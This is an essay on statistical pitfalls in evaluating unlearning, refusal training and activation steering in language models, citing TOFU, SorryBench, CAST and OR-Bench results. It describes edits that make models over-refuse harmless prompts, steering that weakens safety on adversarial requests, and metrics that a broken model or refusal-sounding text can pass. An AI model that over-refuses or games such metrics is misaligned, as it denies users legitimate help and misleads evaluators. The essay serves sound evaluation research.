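*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that leaves the model's weights unchanged and tells it to refuse whenever a question resembles the forget set. The control's forget quality was 0.003 on the 1% split and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the 5% split. These values correspond to nearly equal distances from the retain model, 0.40 and 0.39.

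The number of questions can also change the result from a pass to a fail. ULD is a method that keeps the original model fixed and trains a small add-on to adjust its output. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports that ULD had an average forget quality of 0.169 on the 5% split and 0.012 on the 10% split. If the five runs behind each average were similar, both values imply a distance of about 0.11 from the retain model. ULD therefore seems to have come equally close to the retain model on both splits, although it passed on the 5% split and failed on the 10% split.

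### GUARD-IT's pass and fail

Turani and colleagues propose GUARD-IT, a method that rotates the model's internal activations when a question resembles the forget set. On Llama-3.2-1B, its forget quality was 0.77 on the 1% split and 0.0014 on the 5% split. They attribute the drop partly to the larger test, and write that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude".

The distance did grow, from 0.15 to 0.19, so GUARD-IT probably unlearned ten authors less well than two. But even a distance of 0.15 would have failed the test on 200 questions, with a p-value of about 0.02, and a distance of 0.19 would have passed easily on 40. Despite their warning about detectability, Turani and colleagues claim in their abstract that, on the 1% split, GUARD-IT most closely matches a model that never saw the data. The test has the least power on that split. On the 5% split, GUARD-IT ranks fourth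 of 16 with this model, although the methods above it lose more utility or produce less coherent text.

Comparing methods within one split is safer than comparing splits, because with a fixed number of questions a smaller distance always gives a higher p-value. But a small difference in distance can still change the ranking. With 40 questions, the distance moves in steps of 1/40, and a single step can raise the p-value from 0.77 to 0.92.

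Choosing settings by forget quality increases the effect of luck on the final score. Block and colleagues prioritised forget quality when tuning every method, reasoning that if they favoured utility, a method could win by returning the original model. This is sensible, but when researchers try many settings on a small test, the winning setting is selected partly by chance. Using a fresh set of forget questions for the final score would remove most of this advantage.

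### Passing by damaging the model

A method can also pass by wrecking the model. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may give true and false answers similar probabilities, which can bring its truth ratios close to the retain model's. For example, Block and colleagues report that RMU had an average forget quality of 0.532 and a utility of 0.000 on the 5% split. The match did not hold on the 10% split, where its forget quality was 0.001.

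A damaged model can also get a very low score. In Turani and colleagues' results, gradient ascent got a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ on the 5% split, the lowest possible value with 200 questions, which means the two sets of truth ratios didn't overlap. Untouched models score around 10⁻¹³ on that split, so forget quality ranks a model that forgot nothing above one that gradient ascent had destroyed. The p-value doesn't show that the two models fail in opposite directions.

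### Membership inference

Another way to look for traces of the forget set is a membership-inference attack, which predicts whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most such attacks rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The evaluator runs the attack on the forget set and on similar text that was not in the training data, then computes the AUC, which is the probability that the attack rates a random forget-set text as more likely to be training data than a random text from the other group. An AUC of 1 means the attack separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

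Evaluators want an attack's AUC to be near 0.5 after unlearning, or near its value on the retain model. This target is meaningful only if the attack worked before unlearning. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.52 on the original model and 0.51 on the retain model. A method that did nothing would also score 0.52 and appear to have removed almost every trace of the data.

The attacks do work on TOFU before unlearning. Turani and colleagues ran five on a model that had not been unlearned, and all had an AUC of about 1.00. Koh and colleagues used PrivLeak, a score that compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retain model. Zero is ideal, and negative values mean that traces remain. Before unlearning, their models scored between −99.4 and −100 on every split.

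TOFU is an easy target for these attacks, however. Maini and colleagues trained their models on each answer five times in a short final round. A web page may appear only once in a model's training data, among trillions of other words and long before training ends, so an attack on it could easily do no better than chance. The near-perfect AUCs on TOFU are therefore not evidence that the same attacks would work on web pages. An evaluator can check whether an attack works by first running it on the model before unlearning, and should discard the attack if the result is close to the retain model's.

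Membership inference can reveal unlearning failures that the forget-quality test misses. With Llama-3.2-3B on the 1% split, all eight of Koh and colleagues' methods passed the forget-quality test, but four still had PrivLeak scores between −45 and −64, roughly half the untouched model's score. One of these four was SCE, which applies gradient ascent only to named entities such as people and places. It had a forget quality of 0.77 and a PrivLeak of −64. A fifth method, TNPO, also had a forget quality of 0.77, but its PrivLeak was +72, a sign that it had made the forget answers less likely than a retain model would.

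Unlearning that goes too far is also detectable. GUARD-IT lowered the AUC of four of the five attacks from 1.00 to about 0.25, but an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the guesses and get an AUC of about 0.75, because the forget texts now stand out as unusually improbable. A metric that always counted a lower AUC as better would score this as an excellent result. Turani and colleagues report this problem and measure leakage as the distance from 0.5 in either direction.

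Small samples also make these scores imprecise. With 40 forget texts and 40 unseen ones, an attack that does no better than guessing will often have an AUC anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63. With 400 of each, the range narrows to 0.46–0.54.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and the method passes only if the data rule out anything larger. A small sample therefore makes the method less likely to pass, whereas it makes passing easier when an undetected difference counts as success.

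For forget quality, the evaluator could set a margin on $D$, say 0.2, which is about half the distance of an untouched TOFU model. To allow for sampling error, she adds an allowance to the measured distance and checks that the total stays below the margin:

$$D + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}} < 0.2$$

The square root is the largest possible standard error of the gap between two independent shares, and 1.64 sets the risk of wrongly passing a method at about 5%.

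| Questions | Allowance for error | Largest D that passes | Chance that a perfect method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.12 | About 90% |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Over 99% |

The last column assumes that a perfect method's truth ratios come from the same distribution as the retain model's. Even this method can't pass on TOFU's 1% split, because with 40 questions the smallest distance above zero is 1/40, or 0.025. That split is too small to support a claim of equivalence at this margin. On the larger splits a good method would usually pass, and adding questions would improve its chances. Under the current rule, adding questions makes failure more likely unless the match is perfect.

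Reporting $D$ with its upper limit gives readers most of this information without a pass-or-fail verdict. For GUARD-IT on Llama-3.2-1B, the measured distance on the 1% split is 0.15, with an upper limit of about 0.33, close to the distance of 0.35 for one untouched model. On the 5% split, the distance is 0.19 and the upper limit is about 0.27. The 5% result is therefore better evidence that GUARD-IT came close to the retain model, because its upper limit is lower, even though it fails the usual test and the 1% result passes.

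These limits treat the questions as independent, but questions about the same author are not. An evaluator with 10 or 20 authors can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole authors and recalculating $D$ each time. Two authors are too few for this to work well, which is another reason to use larger forget sets with more authors.

### More than one retain model

If the forget set is large enough, the test will also detect differences that don't matter. With 4,000 questions, a distance of only 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.00009. Two retain models trained on the same data could differ by that much just because they used different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. One retain model might then fail the test when compared with the other.

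Maini and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They chose the truth ratio over plain probabilities partly because retain models trained with different seeds can assign different probabilities to the forget answers. The ratio may vary less, but a comparison with a single retain model can't show how much it varies. They mention a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of a model, but rule this out for language models because of the cost.

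Even a handful of retain models would help, and on TOFU each one needs only a short fine-tuning run. Suppose an evaluator trains five. She can compare them with each other, which gives ten distances that arise from the seed alone, and then compare the unlearned model with each of the five. If the retain models differ from each other by 0.03 to 0.08, a margin of 0.05 would be too strict, because an unlearned model at 0.07 would be within the normal variation between retain models. She should fix the margin before scoring any method, so that nobody can adjust it to favour a particular one.

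The untouched model needs to be trained from several seeds too, since a method may work on one trained copy and not on another. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't test this if every run starts from the same copy. Turani and colleagues averaged GUARD-IT's results over five seeds, but the seeds changed only how the method sorted the forget questions into groups. The small spread they found is evidence that the sorting hardly matters, but it doesn't show whether GUARD-IT would do equally well on a model retrained from a different seed.

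## Measuring refusal training in models that already refuse

Most chat models have had some refusal training before a researcher tries a new method on them, so they may already refuse nearly every request in a standard set of harmful prompts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open chat models on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, so this was not refusal training. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts each model refused.

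| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 79 |
| Average | 90 | 94 |

The average rose from 90% in the untouched models to 94%, and nearly all of the rise came from SOLAR. The average for the other four went from 97.5% to 98%. If someone had presented this run as refusal training and published only the final 94%, it would have looked like a success.

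### Two prompts out of a hundred

Llama-3.2-3B's scores of 97 and 99 differ by two prompts. To judge whether such a difference could be chance, an evaluator can use an exact paired test, which considers only the prompts where the model's behaviour changed. If the training had no real effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. When all $k$ changes go the same way, the p-value is

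$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

When two prompts change, both to refusal, the p-value is 0.5. If three prompts changed to refusal and one changed away from it, the totals would still be 97 and 99, but the p-value would be 0.63.

Even perfect training could not have produced a significant improvement, because the untouched model failed to refuse only three prompts. Three changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25, and it takes six to get below 0.05. On 100 prompts, a model that starts with more than 94 refusals therefore can't show a significant improvement, and four of these five models start above 94.

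More prompts would help, but the evaluator would need hundreds of them. A model that fails on 3% of prompts would fail on about six out of 200, and the training would have to correct all six for the evaluator to detect an improvement. If it corrected only half of the failures and caused no new ones, the evaluator would need about 400 prompts.

SOLAR initially failed to refuse 40 prompts, and its increase of 19 refusals would be statistically significant however the individual prompts changed. Even in the least favourable case, where all 40 failures became refusals and 21 earlier refusals were lost, the p-value would be about 0.02. The same fine-tuning therefore had a detectable effect on the one model with plenty of room to improve. The scores are not enough to determine whether it affected the other four.

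### One model, two very different null scores

The null score also depends on the topic and the benchmark. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made models refuse more by setting to zero the rows of their weight matrices that seem to promote compliance with harmful requests. They measured refusal on two benchmarks, SorryBench and CAST, using the same classifier for both. These are some of the refusal rates for untouched models, in per cent.

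| Untouched model | SorryBench: hate | SorryBench: medical | SorryBench: legal | CAST: hate | CAST: medical | CAST: legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54 | 20 | 30 | 44 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 20 | 100 | 42 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 40 | 90 | 65 | 4 | 1 |

On legal topics, the unedited Llama-3.2-3B refused every SorryBench prompt and almost no CAST prompts. Two versions of the edit raised its CAST score to 33% and 62% but left its SorryBench score at 100%, which Eswar and colleagues call a ceiling effect. An evaluator using only SorryBench would have concluded that the edit did nothing.

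The 100% is also a rough estimate, because each medical and legal score probably comes from only ten prompts. SorryBench has ten questions in each of its 45 categories, and these scores are all multiples of 10%. A model that refused only 75% of such requests in the long run would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time. In one of the comparisons, the same untouched model's legal score is 90%.

Eswar and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to harder prompts in CAST. That is plausible, but when a model with ordinary safety training declines only 1% to 4% of the legal requests, another possible reason is that many of them don't call for a refusal. Evaluators should read a sample of the prompts before treating a low null score as room for improvement. Otherwise, a method could earn a high score by refusing questions that the model was right to answer.

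### Refusing harmless requests

A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would score 100% on any refusal benchmark, but its over-refusal rate would also be 100%. A model that training didn't change would keep both of its original rates. Refusal training has improved a model's judgement only if the model refuses more harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones.

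The harmless requests have to be difficult too. Eswar and colleagues used CAST's harmless prompts, which they matched to the harmful ones, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains 1,000 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The next table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B after edits aimed at hate speech. LRP and IG both estimate how much each row contributes to the model's compliance.

| Rows set to zero | CAST: harmful | CAST: harmless | OR-Bench-Hard: harmless |
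|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 48.8 | – | 30 |
| Chosen by LRP | 82.4 | 0.4 | 78 |
| Chosen by IG | 84.4 | 1.6 | 81 |
| Chosen by LRP and IG together | 84.6 | 0.2 | 83 |
| Chosen at random | 38.4 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Most active rows | 12.4 | 0.4 | 19 |

On CAST alone, the first three edits look excellent, with 34 to 36 points more refusal of harmful requests and almost no over-refusal. But on OR-Bench-Hard, over-refusal rose by 48 to 53 points. The edited models still answered ordinary questions but were much more likely to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. A more extreme example was an edit aimed at adult content, which raised Qwen3-8B's refusal of harmful CAST requests from 9% to 88%. The edited model refused under 3% of CAST's harmless prompts but nearly all of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts, up from 60% before the edit.

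The low over-refusal on CAST is partly a result of how the settings were selected. For each combination of model, method and topic, Eswar and colleagues tried at least 36 settings, discarded those that made the model refuse more than 10% of CAST's harmless prompts, and reported the one that led it to refuse the most harmful requests. They relaxed the limit only once in 70 combinations. Because of this selection, a rate below 10% isn't independent evidence that the edits were careful. CAST's harmless prompts also have a floor effect, since the other three models refused at most 0.2% of them before any edits. Eswar and colleagues also report the OR-Bench-Hard figures, and say that readers need both benchmarks to tell a gain in safety from blanket over-refusal.

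### More cautious or better at judging

A simple model of refusal helps to show whether a method has improved a model's judgement or only made it more cautious. Suppose a language model gives every request a danger score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. If the scores within each set of prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then

$$\text{Refusal} = \Phi(m_{\text{harmful}} - t), \qquad \text{Over-refusal} = \Phi(m_{\text{harmless}} - t)$$

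Here $m$ is the average danger score in each set, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If a model becomes more cautious, $t$ falls and both rates rise. Better judgment instead widens the gap between $m_{\text{harmful}}$ and $m_{\text{harmless}}$.

Before the LRP edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of the harmful hate requests and 30% of OR-Bench-Hard. After the edit, it refused 82.4% and 78%. The formula predicts that lowering the unedited model's refusal threshold until it refused 82.4% of the harmful requests would raise over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard to 67%, so by this comparison the edit did slightly worse than a uniform increase in caution. The edit probably did better on CAST's harmless prompts, where a uniform increase should have raised over-refusal to around 2% and the measured rate was 0.4%.

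Real danger scores may not follow bell curves, and the harmful and harmless prompts in the first comparison come from different benchmarks. The calculation is still a useful check because it roughly estimates how much a model would over-refuse if the intervention had only taught it to refuse more often.

### Damage that a ceiling hides

So far, the ceiling has hidden improvements, but it can hide harm as well. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it runs. Their aim was to reduce over-refusal, and they checked for side effects with three kinds of specificity:

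- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- **Control specificity** means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. Here, it should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- **Robustness specificity** means that the related behaviour also survives a change in the kind of input, such as adversarial wording.

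They tested five steering methods on four models. For the safety columns below, a classifier trained to detect harmful content graded the responses, and a higher score is safer. Figures are percentages, and changes are in percentage points across the five methods.

| Model | Harmless requests answered: untouched | Change | Safety, plain requests: untouched | Change | Safety, adversarial requests: untouched | Change |
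|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 84 | +4 to +10 | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-7B | 84 | +4 to +10 | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3B | 68 | +16 to +32 | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2B | 63 | +9 to +18 | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Every method made every model answer more of the harmless requests. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly stayed within a few points of its starting score, but on adversarial versions it fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé describe the losses for Llama-8B as 35% to 55% relative to its starting score of 55, which is a drop of 19 to 30 percentage points.

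The threshold model shows how a ceiling could produce part of this contrast. Suppose a model is safe on 97% of plain requests and 55% of adversarial ones, and steering raises its threshold by half a standard deviation. The same shift lowers safety by 5 points on the plain requests, to 92%, and by 20 points on the adversarial ones, to 35%. The drop is smaller on plain requests because most of them are so far above the threshold that a small shift doesn't affect them.

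A single threshold shift explains almost all of the effect of one method, LinearProbe. On Llama-8B, LinearProbe lowered safety by 10 points on plain requests and by 30 on adversarial ones, which correspond to threshold shifts of about 0.75 and 0.80. A single shift explains the other results less well. Under every method, Gemma-2B became slightly safer on plain requests and less safe on adversarial ones, which one shift can't do. Steering therefore seems to have done some damage specific to adversarial requests.

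Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason. When they plotted the models' internal activations, adversarial versions of harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than the plain versions did. A steering method that makes the model more likely to answer whatever resembles a harmless request will then also make it more likely to answer the adversarial ones. The plots reduce each activation to two dimensions, so they suggest this mechanism but don't prove it. Adding examples of correctly refused requests to the data used to compute the steering didn't prevent the loss.

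The plain test showed some warning signs too. Three of the five methods lowered Llama-8B's plain safety by 3 or 4 points. Goyal and Daumé count these drops as insignificant, but the untouched model was only 3 points short of full safety, so the methods at least doubled the shortfall, to 6 or 7 points. Near a ceiling, it helps to report failures as well as successes, because a rise in failures from 3 to 7 is harder to dismiss than a fall in safety from 97 to 93. With so few failures, the evaluator also needs many prompts to know whether the increase is real.

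### What counts as a refusal

A score can also be near its maximum because the grading is too generous. A common method is to search each response for typical refusal phrases. The list Glass and colleagues used for comparison has 22 entries, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", and a response counts as a refusal if it contains any of them. A response that called something illegal and then explained how to do it would therefore count as a refusal.

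For their main results, Glass and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each response declined the request. They told this judge to count a warning followed by an answer as compliance. On 3,000 responses, the phrase list classified 63.1% as refusals and the judge 58.6%, and the two agreed on 92.4%. Most of the disagreements were over warnings followed by answers. The researchers reviewed about a fifth of the disagreements and agreed with the judge every time.

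The 4.5-point gap between the two rates is slightly larger than the average rise from 90 to 94 after fine-tuning. An evaluator who took the baseline from one paper and the final score from another could therefore find an improvement of that size only because of the difference in grading. Each response in this test also ended after 100 tokens, so the judge would have counted a model as refusing even if it opened with a long refusal and complied later.

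Eswar and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They chose which rows to remove based on the probability of words that typically open a refusal, and their classifier is sensitive to the same kind of wording. A model that had learned only to begin its responses like a refusal could therefore score well on both measures. They argue that this is unlikely because the effect carried over to SorryBench's unfamiliar categories, but this is only partly reassuring because the same classifier graded SorryBench.

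Grading for harmful content avoids these errors, but it counts nonsense as safe. One of Goyal and Daumé's methods, SSV, damaged Qwen-7B more than any other method did. The model's accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell from 62% to 33%, and its fluency collapsed, yet it still scored as one of the safest versions of Qwen-7B. Its safety score rose from 88% to 93% on plain requests and fell by only 5 points on adversarial requests, the smallest loss of any method on that model.

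It therefore helps to sort responses to harmful requests into three groups: refusals, harmful help, and responses that are neither. An intervention that works moves responses from harmful help to refusal. One that breaks the model moves them into the third group, which a two-way score would count as progress if it measures harmful help, or ignore if it measures refusals.

### Harder prompts and weaker models

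If a model already refuses 97% of the test prompts before refusal training, an evaluator can look for prompts that it refuses less often. In the threshold model, an improvement that raises the score on an easy test from 97% to 99% would raise the score on a harder test from 55% to 72%. With 100 prompts in each test, the 2-point change would be undetectable, while the 17-point change would likely be statistically significant unless many answers also changed from refusal to compliance.

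Harder prompts don't always leave room for improvement. On the same adversarial requests, three of Goyal and Daumé's models scored 55% to 60%, but Llama-3B scored 92%. Evaluators therefore have to measure the null score on each model rather than rely on a benchmark's reputation. They should also keep the plain requests in the test, even if those can't show an improvement, because a lower score on them would be a serious failure.

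She could also test only on prompts that the untouched model failed to refuse. This gives a null score close to zero, as it did for fact editing, but the test can't reveal refusals that the training destroyed. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the untouched model will also refuse some of these prompts by chance the second time. Running it again on the same prompts shows how often that happens.

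Researchers can also start from a model that refuses less, such as SOLAR or a version of a model from before its safety training. This shows more clearly whether a method can teach refusal at all, but not whether it would improve a model that already refuses most harmful requests, which is the kind most developers have. Teaching a model to refuse in the first place may be much easier than correcting the last few failures of a well-trained one.

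### Comparing methods at equal over-refusal

Most methods have a setting that controls their strength, and a stronger setting usually produces more refusals of every kind. Comparing two methods at one setting each may therefore only show which was set stronger. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by testing its method and three steering methods at many strengths. Its method turns a steering direction into small changes to selected parts of a model's weights. The paper plots refusal of adversarial requests against accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. At matched accuracy on these benchmarks, it reports a 17.2% advantage in safety over the best steering method.

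Comparing methods at equal accuracy prevents a method from scoring well by making the model less capable. It does less to control for over-refusal, because few questions in mathematics or programming tests sound dangerous. A model could refuse every harmless question about poisons or knives and keep its accuracy on all three tests. Sun and colleagues measure over-refusal separately, on OR-Bench, so the methods behind the 17.2% figure were not matched on over-refusal.

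To make that comparison, an evaluator runs each method at several strengths and records how often the model refuses hard harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous (over-refusal). She then compares the methods at settings where over-refusal is the same, ideally at the untouched model's rate. If refusal training has no adjustable strength, she can save copies of the model at several stages of training and use those as the settings.

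Suppose an untouched model refuses 55% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55 | 20 |
| Method A, full strength | 85 | 50 |
| Method A, reduced strength | 60 | 20 |
| Method B | 75 | 20 |

At full strength, method A has the highest refusal rate by 10 points. When its strength is reduced until its over-refusal matches the untouched model's 20%, its gain falls from 30 points to 5, while method B's gain is 20. She should choose the reduced setting on one set of prompts and report the scores from another, since a setting that gives 20% over-refusal on one set may not on another.

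## Control runs that show whether a metric can detect a change

If a score stays the same after an intervention, either the intervention had no effect or the metric couldn't detect the effect. If the score changes, the cause may be the intervention, random variation, or damage that any change of that size would have done. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart with control runs, which apply the same prompts and scoring code to models whose scores she can roughly predict.

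| Control run | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | A score with room to improve | The metric can't show an improvement |
| Untouched model again | Almost the same score | Effects no larger than the gap may be noise |
| Sham intervention of equal size | The untouched model's score | Some of the real effect may come from disturbing the model in any way |
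| Positive control (a known real effect) | A clear change | The metric can't detect the effect, so "no change" means nothing |
| Increasing strengths | A larger change at higher strength | The metric has reached its limit, or the model is breaking down |

### Scoring the untouched model twice

Like the pre-edit scores described earlier, the untouched model's scores should come from the same code as the changed model's, here with the intervention strength set to zero.

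McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, checked a surprising result against a run without steering. They steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered ordinary questions. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability. Using a second language model as a judge, they found such restarts in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses.

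The judge found no restarts in 7,892 responses generated without steering. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%, so the judge's errors can't explain the 7.4% rate with steering. The control is less conclusive for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the five models tested, which restarted in only five of 4,948 steered responses (0.1%). If the unsteered responses were divided evenly among the models, each had about 1,580, and finding no restarts in that many is compatible with a rate of up to 0.19%. Judging errors could then account for all five of Gemma-2-2B's restarts.

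A second run of the unchanged model measures noise. Suppose its results differ from the first run's on 12 of 200 prompts. If the changed model differs from the first run on 15 prompts, there is little evidence that the intervention did anything, whereas a difference on 60 would be a lot of evidence.

Choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't remove all of this noise. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a different batch size or processor can change the rounding enough to reverse a close choice between two tokens. *TRACE* (2026) pairs every intervention with an unsteered run in the same configuration, because low-precision runs differ.

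### Sham interventions

A sham intervention disturbs the model as much as the real one but should not be expected to produce the intended effect. For steering, the evaluator can add a vector of the same length as the steering vector but in a random direction. For fine-tuning, she can train the model on unrelated data with answers of similar length, using the same learning rate and number of steps.

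Two of the refusal experiments described earlier included a control close to a sham intervention. Fine-tuning on OpenOrca's general instructions raised average refusal of harmful prompts to 94%, so refusal training would have to exceed 94% to show that its content mattered. In Eswar and colleagues' experiment, removing random rows of Llama-3.1-8B's weights raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 16 points, a third of the increase from removing the rows chosen by LRP. Some of the over-refusal may therefore come from removing any weights at all.

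McKenzie and colleagues used a sham to test an explanation for the restarts. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, they identified 26 features that seemed to be involved in self-correction. Setting these to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Setting random features to zero, the sham, didn't reduce it. The average quality of the first attempt barely changed when the 26 features were removed (from 26.3 to 27.4 out of 100), so general damage probably doesn't explain the drop either.

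The 26 features had been chosen using answers to the same 38 questions, which could have exaggerated the effect. But on new questions, removing the features still reduced successful self-correction by 30% to 45%, from a starting rate of 5.0%.

It can be hard to make a sham intervention the same size as the real one. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it was already zero, and most features are inactive on any given text. Randomly chosen features are therefore a fair comparison only if they are about as active as the features being tested.

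### Positive controls

The absence of restarts in unsteered responses could mean that these models never correct themselves, or that they had nothing to correct. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The judge can therefore detect self-correction in unsteered responses. The result also changed the explanation by showing that off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. With steering on, the model corrected itself only 2% to 3% of the time, and only about half of those corrections succeeded.

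The right positive control depends on the metric. An evaluator could test an over-refusal metric by instructing the model to decline anything that sounds dangerous, a specificity metric by damaging the model on purpose, and an unlearning metric by scoring a retain model.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, published the scores needed for this last check. They compared ten unlearning methods on a model that answers questions about images, and averaged several measures into a forgetting score between 0 and 1. (They call it Forget Quality, but it isn't TOFU's p-value.)

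The untouched model, which learned the material, had a forgetting score of 0.687. The retain model, which never learned it, scored 0.696, so the metric barely distinguishes the two. Gradient ascent scored 0.774 but lowered the model's utility from 0.421 to 0.066, so a higher score doesn't mean a model is closer to the retain model.

Chen and colleagues' overall score, which also includes utility and robustness, has the same weakness. The untouched model scored 0.622, higher than three of the ten methods, and the best two methods scored 0.647. Part of that small lead may come from choosing each method's settings on the same test data used for the reported results.

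ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups for clinical trials, defines "assay sensitivity" as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Suppose patients in a trial improve equally on a new painkiller and an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, perhaps because the patients would have recovered anyway. The result proves little unless the trial could have shown a difference, and including a placebo group is one way to check that it could. Likewise, if two unlearning methods get the same score, the evaluator needs to see that the untouched model scores differently before concluding that both methods worked.

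### Increasing the strength

A positive control usually has a large effect, and a metric that detects it can still miss a smaller one. Running an intervention at several strengths shows where the metric starts to respond. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for example, plots refusal against steering strength. Liu and colleagues tested specificity metrics this way when they gradually weakened an editor's protection for other facts.

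A stronger intervention doesn't always produce a higher score. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at ten strengths. Weak steering left the model little to correct, and strong steering made it repeat itself, so it restarted its answer most often at intermediate strengths, in 2.7% of responses. An evaluator who tried only the strongest setting could have concluded that the model never resists steering.

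The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because there were only about 226 responses at each strength. A rate of 2.7% is about six responses, and the highest rate of successful correction, 1.0%, is about two. The peak is also lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment, which used a separate strength for each feature. Features differ in how strongly they affect the model, so a single setting was too weak for some and too strong for others.

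### TOFU's checks on its own metric

Researchers can test a new metric in advance on models whose knowledge they control. Maini and colleagues did this for forget quality. They wrote down the results they expected from comparing retain models with three other versions of Llama-2-7B: one fine-tuned on all the fictitious authors, one that had seen no TOFU data, and one with random weights. A high p-value means the test detected no difference from the retain model.

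| Model | Forget set: expected | Forget set: found (1%, 5%, 10% splits) | Retain set: expected | Retain set: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all authors | Low | 0.0005, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | High | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Pretrained only | High | 0.17, 0.03, 0.003 | Low | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Random weights | High | 0.0005, 3 × 10⁻¹³, 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Low | Below 10⁻⁶⁵ |

On the forget set, two of the three rows don't match what Maini and colleagues expected, although they write that the results confirm all their expectations. The pretrained model, which was never trained on text about any of the authors in the dataset, passes the usual 0.05 threshold only on the smallest split. The random model fails on every split, about as badly as the model trained on all the data.

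The random model's row may contain a labelling error, because a figure in the same paper gives the row's 10% value, 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹, for the comparison between the fine-tuned model and the retain model. But a low p-value would also make sense for a random model. It should give true and false answers nearly the same probability per token, so its truth ratios would all be close to 1, while a retain model's ratios vary from question to question. The test responds to any difference between the two distributions, including a difference in spread.

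The pretrained model's result probably has a similar cause, since it never learned TOFU's answer style from the other authors. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles one particular retain model, so a model can fail the test even if it learned nothing from the forget set.

### Pools of models with and without the knowledge

Three models are too few to show how often a metric is wrong. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on 60 models trained from Llama-3.2-1B. Of these, 30 had learned about the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set and 30 hadn't.

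They varied the training so that a metric couldn't succeed by detecting a particular format. In the first pool, some models learned the facts from the original questions, some from reworded answers and some from biographies. In the second, some models were trained only on the other authors, some also on the forget questions with wrong answers, and some also on biographies of real celebrities. They trained each version at five learning rates and saved a copy after five and after ten passes through the data.

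A metric's faithfulness is the AUC for separating the pool of models that have the knowledge from the pool that lack it. Pairing each model in one pool with each model in the other gives 900 pairs, so a faithfulness of 0.95 means the metric orders 855 of them correctly.

Dorna and colleagues then tested robustness on about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept only models that the metric classed as unlearned and that had lost no more than 20% of their utility. They changed each model in two ways and scored it again. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, here in four bits, and can't teach the model anything. Relearning trains it once more on the forget set. If $m$ is a score that rises with knowledge, the two robustness scores are

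$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\ 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retain model}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

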